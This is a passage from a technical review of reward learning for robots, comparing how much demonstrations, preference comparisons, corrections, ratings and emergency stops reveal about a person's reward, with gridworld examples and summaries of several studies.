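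In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) trained policies to imitate demonstrations that one person gave using three control methods, with 100 demonstrations per task for each method. Hand guidance produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did worse for pressing a bottle of hand sanitiser, because replaying the arm's positions doesn't reproduce the force of the press. In a separate study, 12 people needed less practice with hand guidance but preferred remote control for collecting a lot of data, partly because moving the arm was tiring.

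That objection matters less for DemPref, which needs only one demonstration. If participants had guided the Fetch arm by hand, both systems would probably have improved, but the one that relied on five demonstrations had more room to improve. The study's result may therefore reflect the use of keyboard control as much as it reflects demonstrations in general.

Answering queries takes less physical effort than guiding a robot arm by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared workload ratings from 12 people who answered queries with ratings from 12 others who had guided an arm in an earlier study. Average physical demand was 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Total workload was 17.4 for queries and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.205). With physical demand excluded, the two scores were almost the same.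 This fits the Fetch study, in which DemPref needed fewer demonstrations but people did not find it significantly easier.

### People who drive differently from how they want to be driven

Better controls don't help if people demonstrate behaviour they don't want from the robot. Basu, Yang and colleagues studied this problem in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, the students drove a course with 14 driving tasks. In the second, they sat as passengers while the simulated car performed some of those tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the student's own and another student's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

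Overall, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.0121). They tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs (correlation 0.86), but they were often wrong about which style that was. Their actual driving correlated only 0.40 with what they thought was their driving, and in each task 46% to 67% of them failed to identify their own style.

The preference for caution was significant in only two of the four test tasks. In another, which involved changing lanes behind a slowing car, the average preferred style was more aggressive than the students' own. The statistical test also pooled about 60 ratings from 15 people, so it may overstate how certain the result is. The simulator had no physical motion, and students could choose only among four styles, so the study doesn't show how cautiously they would ideally want the car to drive.

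When people consistently drive differently from how they want a car to drive, more demonstrations can't correct the resulting error in the learned reward. Preference queries can, because they ask the person to judge the driving as a passenger. But DemPref starts with the demonstrations, so the first answers must correct that error before they can refine the reward. The ordering theorem doesn't account for this, because its measure of information assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct.

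### Correcting the demonstrations' mistakes

Merker and colleagues address a related problem. A person who has to attend to several things at once often neglects some of them, and the demonstrations then give the robot misleading weights for the neglected features. Their method identifies these features from how much they vary across demonstrations, and uses a language model to pick out features that are irrelevant to the task. It then edits the belief before the first query:

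1. For features the person handled well, it keeps what the demonstrations suggest.
2. For neglected features, it discards that information and treats all weights as equally plausible.
3. For irrelevant features, it keeps the weights close to zero.

Selecting queries by information gain then focuses them on the neglected features without further instructions, because the robot is most uncertain about those features. If the person demonstrating the cup task had paid no attention to the vase, the robot would discard what it had inferred about the vase and use preference queries to learn about it.

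Merker and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks in which an arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. The baseline used the demonstrations as they were and also chose queries by information gain. The edited belief led to rewards that were 13% better on average after five queries and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain in any condition was 30.8%, after four queries.

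The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about, which is roughly what the participant in the Fetch study asked for. In a study with 12 people, the edited belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward after ten queries (p < 0.001), and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer. However, the researchers told the robot which feature had been neglected, so the results don't account for errors in detecting it.

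Explanations can be too narrow. When only one feature had been neglected, simulated performance rose and then fell as the robot kept asking about that feature alone. For example, the robot could learn from the answers whether the person wanted the arm to stay away from the laptop, but not how much that mattered compared with keeping the cup upright. Some participants noticed the same problem, and one was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

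The method would probably miss the kind of bias that Basu and colleagues found. If a driver always kept the same short distance, the robot would treat that consistency as a sign of careful control and keep the wrong weight. Edits also can't restore a feature that is missing from the robot's list. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that when a feature was missing, DemPref got worse with each additional answer because the robot attributed the answers to the features on its list.

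## What demonstrations and comparisons each rule out in a gridworld

With a physical arm, it is hard to separate the effect of the feedback type from the effects of awkward controls and human error. A gridworld, a simulated board on which a robot moves from cell to cell, avoids both problems. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used small gridworlds to work out which reward weights each type of feedback leaves possible. They assume that the reward is linear in features the robot knows, and that the person knows the true weights and never makes a mistake.

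### Feedback as constraints on the weights

If the person prefers trajectory ξ⁺ to trajectory ξ⁻, the true weights must satisfy

w·[Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)] ≥ 0.

Each constraint of this kind rules out half the space of possible weights. A comparison gives one constraint, while a demonstration gives many because the demonstrated trajectory must score at least as high as every alternative from the same starting point. As in the cup example, a demonstration can therefore show that the person wants the goal reached, while a comparison of two paths that both reach it cannot.

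Larian and colleagues also consider corrections, in which the person improves one of the robot's attempts, and emergency stops, in which the person halts an attempt. Each gives a single constraint. A corrected attempt must score at least as high as the original, and staying put after an emergency stop must score at least as high as carrying on.

A policy's behavioural equivalence class is the set of all weights under which that policy is optimal. Brown and Niekum used this idea in 2019 to choose informative demonstrations. Larian and colleagues extend it to any mixture of feedback by taking all the weights that satisfy every constraint. They measure ambiguity as the volume of this region, counting only weight vectors of length at most 1. With two features, the region is a slice of a disk.

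### An example with three routes

Suppose a robot can take three routes across a board, collecting red and blue tokens on the way. Route A collects four of each, route B collects three red, and route C collects two blue, so Φ(A) = (4, 4), Φ(B) = (3, 0) and Φ(C) = (0, 2). The table shows what four possible people would want.

| Weights on red and blue | R(A), R(B), R(C) | Route demonstrated | Full ranking |
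|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8, 3, 2 | A | A, B, C |
| (1, 3) | 16, 3, 6 | A | A, C, B |
| (1, −1) | 0, 3, −2 | B | B, A, C |
| (−1, 1) | 0, −3, 2 | C | C, A, B |

If the true weights are (1, 1), the person demonstrates route A. This gives two constraints, A over B and A over C, which together leave 36% of the disk. The weights (1, 3) remain possible however many times the person demonstrates, because every perfect demonstration shows route A.

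A single comparison of A with B leaves 50% of the disk, so it rules out less than the demonstration does. If the person then compares B with C and prefers B, only 20% remains, and (1, 3) is no longer possible. Two well-chosen comparisons therefore rule out more than any number of demonstrations. The preference for A over C follows from the other two preferences.

### Five queries and unlimited queries

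Larian and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld with two types of cell, white and gray. With five randomly chosen pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

The paper also varies the number of queries from 1 to 20, with 100 random samples for each setting. A single demonstration left only a small region of possible rewards, and further demonstrations changed it little. Comparisons started with a much larger region and came close to demonstrations only after about 15 queries. Demonstrations still ruled out more at 20 queries, although the paper describes comparisons as overtaking them as the number of queries grows. Comparisons have the advantage only in the calculation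 for unlimited data.

### Why unlimited comparisons rule out more

Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a strictly smaller region than demonstrations do. The argument has four steps:

1. Every demonstration constraint states that an optimal trajectory is at least as good as some alternative from the same start.
2. The person could have given the same information by comparing those two trajectories. Any weights that satisfy all possible comparisons therefore satisfy all possible demonstrations too.
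3. Demonstrations never compare two suboptimal trajectories with each other, such as routes B and C. Some weights can therefore fit every demonstration but rank such a pair in the wrong order, as (1, 3) does when the true weights are (1, 1).
4. Comparing that pair removes those weights, so the region shrinks.

The third step does not work in every environment. If the three routes had features (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 0), a demonstration of the best one would already imply the order of the other two, so comparisons would add no information. The paper's appendix excludes such cases by assumption.

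The second step also has a gap when two trajectories tie for optimal. Demonstrating both shows that they are equally good, but the proposition counts only comparisons in which one trajectory is strictly better. Letting the person answer "equally good" would close the gap.

### How many bits an answer can give

An answer cannot provide more information about the weights than there was uncertainty about the answer. A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most 1 bit. A demonstration is a choice among N trajectories and can provide up to log₂ N bits. A robot that makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, can follow about a million sequences, so its demonstration provides at most 20 bits.

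A demonstration usually provides far less than this limit, because many rewards lead to the same best trajectory. Suppose the four people in the table are equally likely, so identifying the right one takes 2 bits. The demonstration will be route A half the time and routes B and C a quarter of the time each, which gives 1.5 bits. A second demonstration adds nothing. Comparing B with C splits the four people into two pairs and gives 1 bit. Comparing A with whichever of the two was preferred then identifies the person.

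A robot that can calculate these quantities can choose the type of feedback as well as the question. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues built such a system in *INQUIRE* and tested it with a simulated teacher. It could ask for demonstrations, preferences, corrections or yes-or-no ratings. When all four were treated as equally burdensome for the teacher, the robot began with one demonstration in each of the three tasks that allowed them. It then switched to preferences, though in one task it occasionally asked for another demonstration. As in the example, repeated demonstrations from the same starting state were nearly identical and added little.

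### What a demonstrator's mistakes reveal

Imperfect demonstrations can distinguish the weights (1, 1) from (1, 3), although perfect ones cannot. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the person sometimes takes a worse route, and the weights affect how often they make mistakes and which kinds they make.

| Weights | Chance of demonstrating A | Chance of demonstrating B | Chance of demonstrating C |
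|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 99.1% | 0.67% | 0.25% |
| (1, 3) | 99.995% | 0.0002% | 0.0045% |

A person with weights (1, 1) makes a mistake about once in 110 demonstrations and is 2.7 times as likely to take B as C. A person with weights (1, 3) makes a mistake about once in 21,000 demonstrations and is 20 times as likely to take C as B.

Learning from these mistakes takes many demonstrations. Suppose the robot initially considers the two sets of weights equally likely. If the true weights are (1, 3), it needs about 330 flawless demonstrations before the odds in their favour reach 20 to 1. If the true weights are (1, 1), the first mistake takes 110 demonstrations on average. At that point, a demonstration of C would make (1, 1) about 20 times as likely as (1, 3), and a demonstration of B would make it over 1,000 times as likely. If the robot instead asks the person to compare B with C, the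 odds pass 20 to 1 after two answers in favour of B or three in favour of C.

These figures also assume that the robot knows β. A person with weights (1, 3) and β = 0.5 makes mistakes almost as often as one with weights (1, 1) and β = 1, so a robot that didn't know β would have to tell them apart by which wrong route the person takes. Reaching 20 to 1 would then take about four mistakes, or roughly 450 demonstrations.

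Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a general version of this result. In some simple environments, perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely. The proof assumes the robot knows the exact probability of every action, which it could learn only from unlimited demonstrations.

Other departures from perfect behaviour can be informative much sooner. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if their reward gave enough weight to speed. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead gave about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the reward, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead gave almost none.

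The robot benefits only if it knows how the person falls short of perfect behaviour. When Chan and colleagues had it treat people's systematic biases as random noise, its inferences were sometimes worse than its initial belief.

### Reward changes that feedback cannot detect

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which changes to the true reward would leave the feedback the same, even if the robot had unlimited data. They do not assume a linear reward, so each combination of state, action and next state can have any reward. The table leaves out changes to the rewards of combinations that never occur.

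| Unlimited feedback | Reward changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in the states the demonstrator visits |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann mistakes | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least scaling, and shaping that changes every total by the same amount |
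| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping that changes every total by the same amount |
| Boltzmann comparisons of clips of any length | None |

Comparisons with Boltzmann mistakes reveal more than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes indicates how large the difference in reward is. With β = 1, a person who chooses B over C 73% of the time sees a reward difference of 1, and one who chooses B 93% of the time sees a difference of 2.6. Error-free answers would be the same in both cases. Inferring these differences requires that the mistakes follow the Boltzmann model exactly and that the robot knows β.

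How much better one route is than another matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the robot must choose between route B and a slippery path that turns into route A 20% of the time and route C 80% of the time. With weights (1, 1), the slippery path is worth 3.2 on average and B is worth 3, so the robot should take the slippery path. With weights (1, 0.2), the slippery path is worth 1.28 on average and B is still worth 3, so the robot should take B. Both sets of weights rank the routes in the order A, B, C, so no error-free comparison of two routes can distinguish the weights. A demonstration can distinguish them because it shows whether the person takes the slippery path or B.

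Larian and colleagues found that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations, but in all their experiments, every action has a predictable result. Their finding does not carry over to environments like this one, because deciding whether to take the slippery path is a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, which no comparison of two single trajectories reproduces.

The last row of the table also assumes that the person can compare clips of different lengths, even a single step with an empty clip, as Skalse and colleagues allow. In practice, people usually compare clips of equal length. Such comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every step, even when that constant changes the best policy, as in Knox and colleagues' example.

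Skalse and colleagues also show that if two sources miss different changes, combining them leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. But most sources miss similar changes in a single environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting feedback in several environments.

### Why one environment may not be enough

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback of every type in one environment can leave ambiguity about the reward that feedback in another environment would resolve. The cup example contains a simple case. If there is no vase on the table, the reward weight for the vase doesn't affect any preference, so feedback from that table can't reveal it.

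The general proof uses a change to the weights that alters the reward difference between some pair of trajectories in the second environment but not between any pair in the first. Adding a large enough multiple of this change to the true weights reverses a preference in the second environment and leaves all feedback from the first the same. Such a change exists whenever trajectories in the second environment differ in a way that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce.

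Environments with the same features can differ in how much their demonstrations narrow down the reward weights. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 boards of two by three cells and calculated which reward weights remained possible after every optimal demonstration on each board. Some boards left only a narrow region of weights, while others, usually those with more gray cells, left a much larger one.

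Skalse and colleagues give a more pessimistic result for rewards that depend on where an action leads. They prove that a learned reward can be wrong by any amount wherever a new environment responds differently to an action. For example, suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, with rewards of 10 and −10. Demonstrations cannot distinguish these rewards from a reward of 0 for both outcomes, because the average is the same. But in a new environment where the action always has the first outcome, the two reward functions differ by 10. This ambiguity does not arise in Larian and colleagues' gridworlds, where the reward depends only on the current state and action.

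### Fifty environments and the lava worlds

To see how much the choice of environment matters, Larian and colleagues generated two sets of 50 environments, one of plain gridworlds and one in which the robot had to reach a goal without touching lava. Within each set, the layout varied but the true weights stayed the same. The robot received feedback in some of the environments, learned a reward with Abbeel and Ng's widest-margin method, and then acted in ten environments it had never seen. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times.

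The teaching method, HSCOT, starts by listing every constraint that feedback in the training environments could provide. It repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most remaining constraints, until the chosen environments cover them all. It then picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way. The baseline spread the same number of queries at random across the training environments.

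With HSCOT, the robot lost no reward compared with the optimal policy in the unseen plain gridworlds, whichever type of feedback it received. Its losses in the unseen lava worlds were close to zero. With random feedback, it did worse in every case. Demonstrations required the fewest environments, an average of 4.3 plain gridworlds and 5.5 lava worlds. Comparisons required 6.3 and 7.5. Emergency stops required 12 lava worlds and still left an average loss of 0.188 across the 50 lava worlds mapped in the paper's appendix, while the other types of feedback left none.

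HSCOT uses the true weights to choose feedback, so the results show how much a well-informed teacher can achieve. A robot choosing its own queries has only an uncertain belief about the weights and would probably need more queries. HSCOT also covers every constraint by design, so its complete coverage in the experiments is not evidence that it would work with fewer queries.

In the lava worlds, random comparisons did worse than random emergency stops, although emergency stops left the largest region in the earlier analysis. The true weights were −8 for standing on lava, −2 for standing next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step, so avoiding lava mattered most. People usually stopped the robot when it was about to enter lava, and each stop gave direct information about the lava weight. Two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava. If 5% of trajectories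 touched it, for instance, only about one random pair in ten would differ this way.

The volume of the remaining region doesn't fully predict how well the robot will act, because ambiguity about a step penalty of 0.05 adds as much to it as ambiguity about lava. The result also depends on choosing queries at random. A robot that chose them by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues propose, would tend to avoid pairs whose answers it could already predict.

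The assumption that the person makes no errors matters here too, because under strict constraints a single mistake can rule out the true weights. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

### Acting well without resolving the ambiguity

Ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward leads to the same decision. As long as route A is available, a robot has no reason to find out whether the weights are (1, 1) or (1, 3). If an obstacle blocks route A, the robot has to choose between B and C, and the right choice depends on the weights.

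*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards not yet ruled out. In the example, taking B loses nothing if the weights are (1, 1) but 3 points if they are (1, 3). Taking C loses at most 1 point, so it is the safer choice. The robot can reduce the worst-case average loss to 0.75 by taking C three-quarters of the time and B the rest. If the person compared B with C, the loss would fall to zero, whereas more perfect demonstrations of A would leave it unchanged.

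Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies this principle to predicting how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. In a small simulation, a person called Alice assigns values to a ball, a square and a triangle that lie on a three-lane road. The robot receives one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, then has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left.

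The rewards that fit this feedback put the difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL predicts the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most existing methods would use an arbitrary reward from the set, so their error could reach 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so the prediction was fairly close, but the robot could not have known this. The range includes positive and negative values, so the six pieces of feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

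## Several kinds of feedback from the same simulated teacher

On small boards, Larian and colleagues could list every constraint that a piece of feedback places on the reward weights. Nobody can do that when the reward is a neural network and the robot is a simulated humanoid, but researchers can still compare kinds of feedback by experiment. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated a teacher with a program that has access to the task's true reward and can give six kinds of feedback. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and measured how well a robot performed after practising with that model.

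### Six kinds of feedback from one reward

Six of the ten simulated tasks involved locomotion, three involved driving and one involved a robot arm. For each task, the researchers trained expert policies on the true reward and saved 20 copies at different stages of training. The teacher judged clips of up to 50 steps from these copies, some clumsy and some skilled. The table shows how the program produced each kind of feedback and how the reward model used it.

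| Feedback | What the program does | What the reward model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts a clip's total reward into one of ten equal bands | Predict the rating |
| Comparison | Picks the clip with the higher total, leaving out near-ties | Score the better clip higher |
| Demonstration | Resets the simulator to the start of a clip, lets four experts continue from there, and keeps the best run if it beats the clip | Score the expert's run above random behaviour |
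| Correction | Pairs that same run with the original clip | Score the expert's run above the original |
| Description | Groups similar states and actions and reports the group's average reward | Predict the average |
| Descriptive preference | Picks the group with the higher average | Score the better group higher |

Each dataset held about 10,000 items. The reward model stayed fixed while the robot practised.

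### How demonstrations and comparisons ranked

With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies. This is unsurprising, since each description gives the network the average true reward for a small region of states and actions. In the Swimmer task, though, demonstrations beat every other kind of feedback. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. In Swimmer and Ant, every learned reward did much worse than the true one.

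Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward than those learned from other kinds of feedback, but this correlation was a poor predictor of how well the robot would perform. In Humanoid, the reward learned from demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward and still produced a nearly expert policy. Some rewards in Ant produced mediocre policies even though they correlated well.

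Metz and colleagues then introduced errors into the feedback. For comparisons, they added noise to the true rewards before the program chose, so it mostly chose wrongly when the rewards were close. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions. As the noise grew, rewards from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than rewards from demonstrations, which had started lower. Noise affected rewards from descriptions least. It often harmed the policies less than the rewards, and moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, especially with corrections.

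This is weak evidence that demonstrations withstand human error better. A person who makes a mistake during a demonstration drifts off course and has to recover, whereas adding noise to a finished recording leaves the overall run intact. The researchers call their assumption about noise simplistic, and add that it may understate the mistakes people make in comparisons by misclicking or misunderstanding.

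With less feedback, every kind did worse, but comparisons remained relatively efficient. In Larian and colleagues' gridworlds, by contrast, demonstrations had the advantage when feedback was scarce. This may be because the gridworld reward model had to rank a demonstrated trajectory above every alternative from the same start, while the model here only has to rank it above random behaviour.

### Averaging separate reward models

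Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by putting the six reward models on a common scale and averaging their outputs. A second version gave more weight to models whose outputs were more certain for a given state and action. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, it did no better than the single kinds did on average.

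The choice of which kinds of feedback to combine seems to matter. In an earlier trial on HalfCheetah, every pair without corrections scored higher than either kind alone, while adding corrections, the weakest kind in that trial, tended to lower the score. That trial covered one task with four training runs per setting, and on a new task nobody would know in advance which kind to leave out.

### Learning one reward from all the feedback

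Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, train a single reward network on four kinds of feedback, each with its own formula for how a person with a given reward would respond:

- For comparisons, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.
- For demonstrations, the person picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is the most reward still available after that action.
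- For ratings, the person's noisy impression of a clip falls between two cut-off points, which need not be evenly spaced.
- For emergency stops, the chance of stopping at a given moment is 1 − exp(−λ·loss), where the loss is the reward the robot has recently given up by acting badly and λ is the person's strictness.

The network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state. The training objective combines the sum of the logarithms of the four probabilities with two penalties, one for straying far from a starting belief and one for disagreement between the reward and a second network that estimates Q. With the second network, the method doesn't have to solve a new planning problem after every update.

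Converting demonstrations into comparisons can lose information, as the cup example shows. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a demonstration of path A is 1.9 times as probable from someone who minds the vase as from someone who ignores it, because the second person would often take the shorter path B. If the robot records only that path A is better than staying still, the ratio is 1, since both people would say so 88% of the time. With separate formulas for demonstrations and comparisons, the demonstration keeps its factor of 1.9. An answer preferring A to B multiplies this by another 1.9, giving 3.6.

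Someone has to set or estimate β for each kind of feedback, but they don't have to decide how many comparisons a demonstration is worth.

### More kinds of feedback or just more feedback

Baur and colleagues tested the method on three gridworlds and three standard control problems: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). A score of 100 means performance equal to that of a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 means performance equal to random behaviour. For the gridworlds, they used one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops.

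| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 77.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 75.6 | 93.5 |

Averaging separately trained rewards, as Metz and colleagues had done, scored 54.9, 94.1 and 47.3 on the three grids and 59.9 on LunarLander. A sampling method that approximates Bayes' rule more closely performed no better than MAVRL on the grids and took about 30 times as long.

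Adding comparisons to demonstrations clearly helped only on the grid with a trap. On LunarLander, adding 256 comparisons to 32 demonstrations lowered the score. If the robot's model of the person is correct, extra comparisons should help on average, so this loss probably comes from the approximation or the training.

In this table, the robot with all four kinds of feedback also had the most feedback. The researchers therefore ran a second test with the same total number of feedback items for every combination, 64 in most tasks and 256 in LunarLander, and searched for the best way to divide them among the kinds in each combination.

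| Task, equal totals | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | Demonstrations and ratings | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 45.4 | 67.5 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 45.0 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 94.0 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

Most of the advantage of using all four kinds of feedback disappeared on the grids, so a large part of it had come from having more feedback. Acrobot and CartPole were too easy to show differences between the combinations. The grid scores are also unstable. On the cliff grid, demonstrations alone scored 80.4 in the first test, with a single demonstration, and 45.4 in the second, with a larger budget. Still, demonstrations and ratings together did well on two grids, so some combinations seem to work better than the same amount of one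 kind.

Mixing kinds of feedback also gave some protection against a wrong model of the person. When the simulated teacher's comparisons were almost random but the robot assumed they were reliable, a robot with all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its score on every grid. With comparisons alone, it kept between 25% and 79%. Unreliable demonstrations did more damage, and the robot with all four kinds kept only 38% of its score on the cliff grid, 50% on the sparse grid and 77% on the trap grid. It had assumed that nearly every demonstrated action was the best one available, so a demonstrator who wandered misled it at every step.

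### Comparing a demonstration with its neighbours

Mehta and Losey take the opposite approach in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They convert all feedback into comparisons but choose the alternatives more carefully. The method bends each demonstration into many smooth variants and trains a neural network to score the original above them. If one variant of path A bends into the vase, the robot can learn that collisions are bad, which it could not learn by comparing path A with staying still.

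The learned reward has to score a corrected piece of motion above both the robot's original motion and the variants of the correction. Preferences are treated as ordinary comparisons. The designer sets the weight of each kind of feedback by choosing the number of variants per item, whereas in MAVRL, formulas determine the weights. A trajectory optimiser then finds the best motion under the learned reward, so the person doesn't have to stand beside the robot while it learns by trial and error.

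The method assumes the person's motion is better than nearby alternatives. If path A swings wider round the vase than the person intended, the method treats a tighter path that still clears the vase as worse. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who cannot reach across a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. They suggest this person could still compare two complete motions correctly.

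In one simulation, 15 simulated people taught a robot arm two cup-carrying tasks, with six pieces of feedback each. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences produced better motions than six pieces of any one kind or three each of any two kinds. Corrections alone beat an even mix of demonstrations and preferences, although corrections had been the weakest kind of feedback in Metz and colleagues' trial. In this simulation, the robot retrained and moved again after each correction, so the next correction addressed whatever was still wrong, whereas Metz and colleagues collected their corrections in advance.

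### When the robot lacks a relevant feature

Another simulation compared this method with DemPref, which relies on a list of features. The 500 simulated teachers gave different weights to three features: an arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each teacher gave one demonstration and answered ten queries. With all three features on its list, DemPref did better than the neural network. With one missing, DemPref got worse as the answers accumulated, and the network, which had no list, overtook it.

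The cup example shows how correct answers can teach the robot the wrong weight. Suppose the robot's list contains delivery and path length but not collisions, and the person chooses path A over path B 73% of the time because of the vase. Both paths deliver the cup and A is longer, so the robot can explain the answers only by concluding that the person likes long paths. If it starts with even odds between weights of +1 and −1 on length, then after ten answers, seven of them for path A, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of +1, and more answers make it more confident in that wrong weight.

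Mehta and Losey also had 15 people teach a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks. Each person used four methods and gave six pieces of feedback with each. The unified method produced better motions than adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and Ibarz and colleagues' Atari method on all three tasks, and better ones than behaviour cloning on one. Participants thought it had learned the task best, but they did not find it significantly easier to use.

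The methods differed in their algorithms as well as their feedback, so we cannot tell from this study whether mixing kinds of feedback caused the improvement. Ibarz and colleagues designed their method for thousands of answers, but here it received two demonstrations and four answers. Sessions with their method and the adversarial method also took more than 15 minutes, compared with about 10 for the other two, which may have affected the ratings.

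### What a simulated teacher leaves out

A simulated teacher makes it easy to compare kinds of feedback, but it gives each kind advantages that a person would not. In Metz and colleagues' experiments, comparisons had a more accurate source than demonstrations. The comparisons came directly from the true reward, while the demonstrations came from policies that had trained on that reward for up to two million steps and, as the researchers point out, were still not optimal.

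The experiments also counted a demonstration and a comparison as one item each, regardless of the labour involved. This favours demonstrations, and it means the results don't show which is the better use of a person's time. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours. Nobody could give the 10,000 demonstrations, because many of them begin in the middle of a movement, and a person would have to take over a simulated body's joints at that instant.

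*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compared preferences with simpler labels by total feedback time, calculated as the number of queries multiplied by the average time each took. A label took less time than a comparison, but after 20 minutes of feedback the preference-based methods performed considerably better. Plain preferences did not clearly make the agent safer.

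Researchers also try to imitate human inconsistency. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts five standard kinds of scripted error: choosing at random more often when two clips have similar rewards, giving more weight to the end of a clip, answering wrongly at a fixed rate, skipping uninformative queries, and calling near-ties equal. All five start from the true reward, so none represents a person who wants something other than that reward, like the contractors who penalised every death in Montezuma's Revenge.

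Replacing the program with people has sometimes made little difference for comparisons and ratings. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with scripted comparisons and 75.5 with human ones, although the score on one walking dataset fell from 108.1 to 90.8. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to runs with similar rewards, but policies trained on their ratings were only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. Neither result covers demonstrations, and in the Fetch study people's demonstrations were noticeably worse than a program's.

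How many mistakes people make can also change which kind of feedback is better. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when a person acts very suboptimally, even if β is the same for both. One likely reason is that an error-prone demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of mediocre trajectories, while a query can offer two that differ sharply. The paper also found that overestimating a person's rationality can badly damage the learned reward, and that fitting β to real data for each kind of feedback helps.

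### Making pizza with 21 people

*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of explicit and implicit feedback, first with simulated people and then with real ones. A robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who assembles a pizza. The person may have preferences about the order of the ingredients and how many are on the table at once. The person gives explicit feedback by pressing one of two buttons to tell the robot whether its last action was acceptable. The person's own actions are implicit feedback, because someone who adds cheese before sauce probably wants the robot to pass them in that order. The robot treats each action as a Boltzmann choice among the available actions and uses both kinds of feedback to estimate one set of weights.

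The table shows the error in the estimated weights and how often a robot acting on them would fail to choose the best action. The simulated figures are averages over three levels of human rationality.

| Feedback | Weight error, simulated people | Weight error, real people | Wrong robot actions, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33.3% |
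| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36.4% |

In simulation, combining the two sources of feedback cut the error by more than a third compared with the better single source (p < 0.0001). With real people, it cut the error by 7%, and the overall effect of feedback type was not significant (p = 0.07). The robot's actions would have been slightly worse with both sources than with the person's actions alone.

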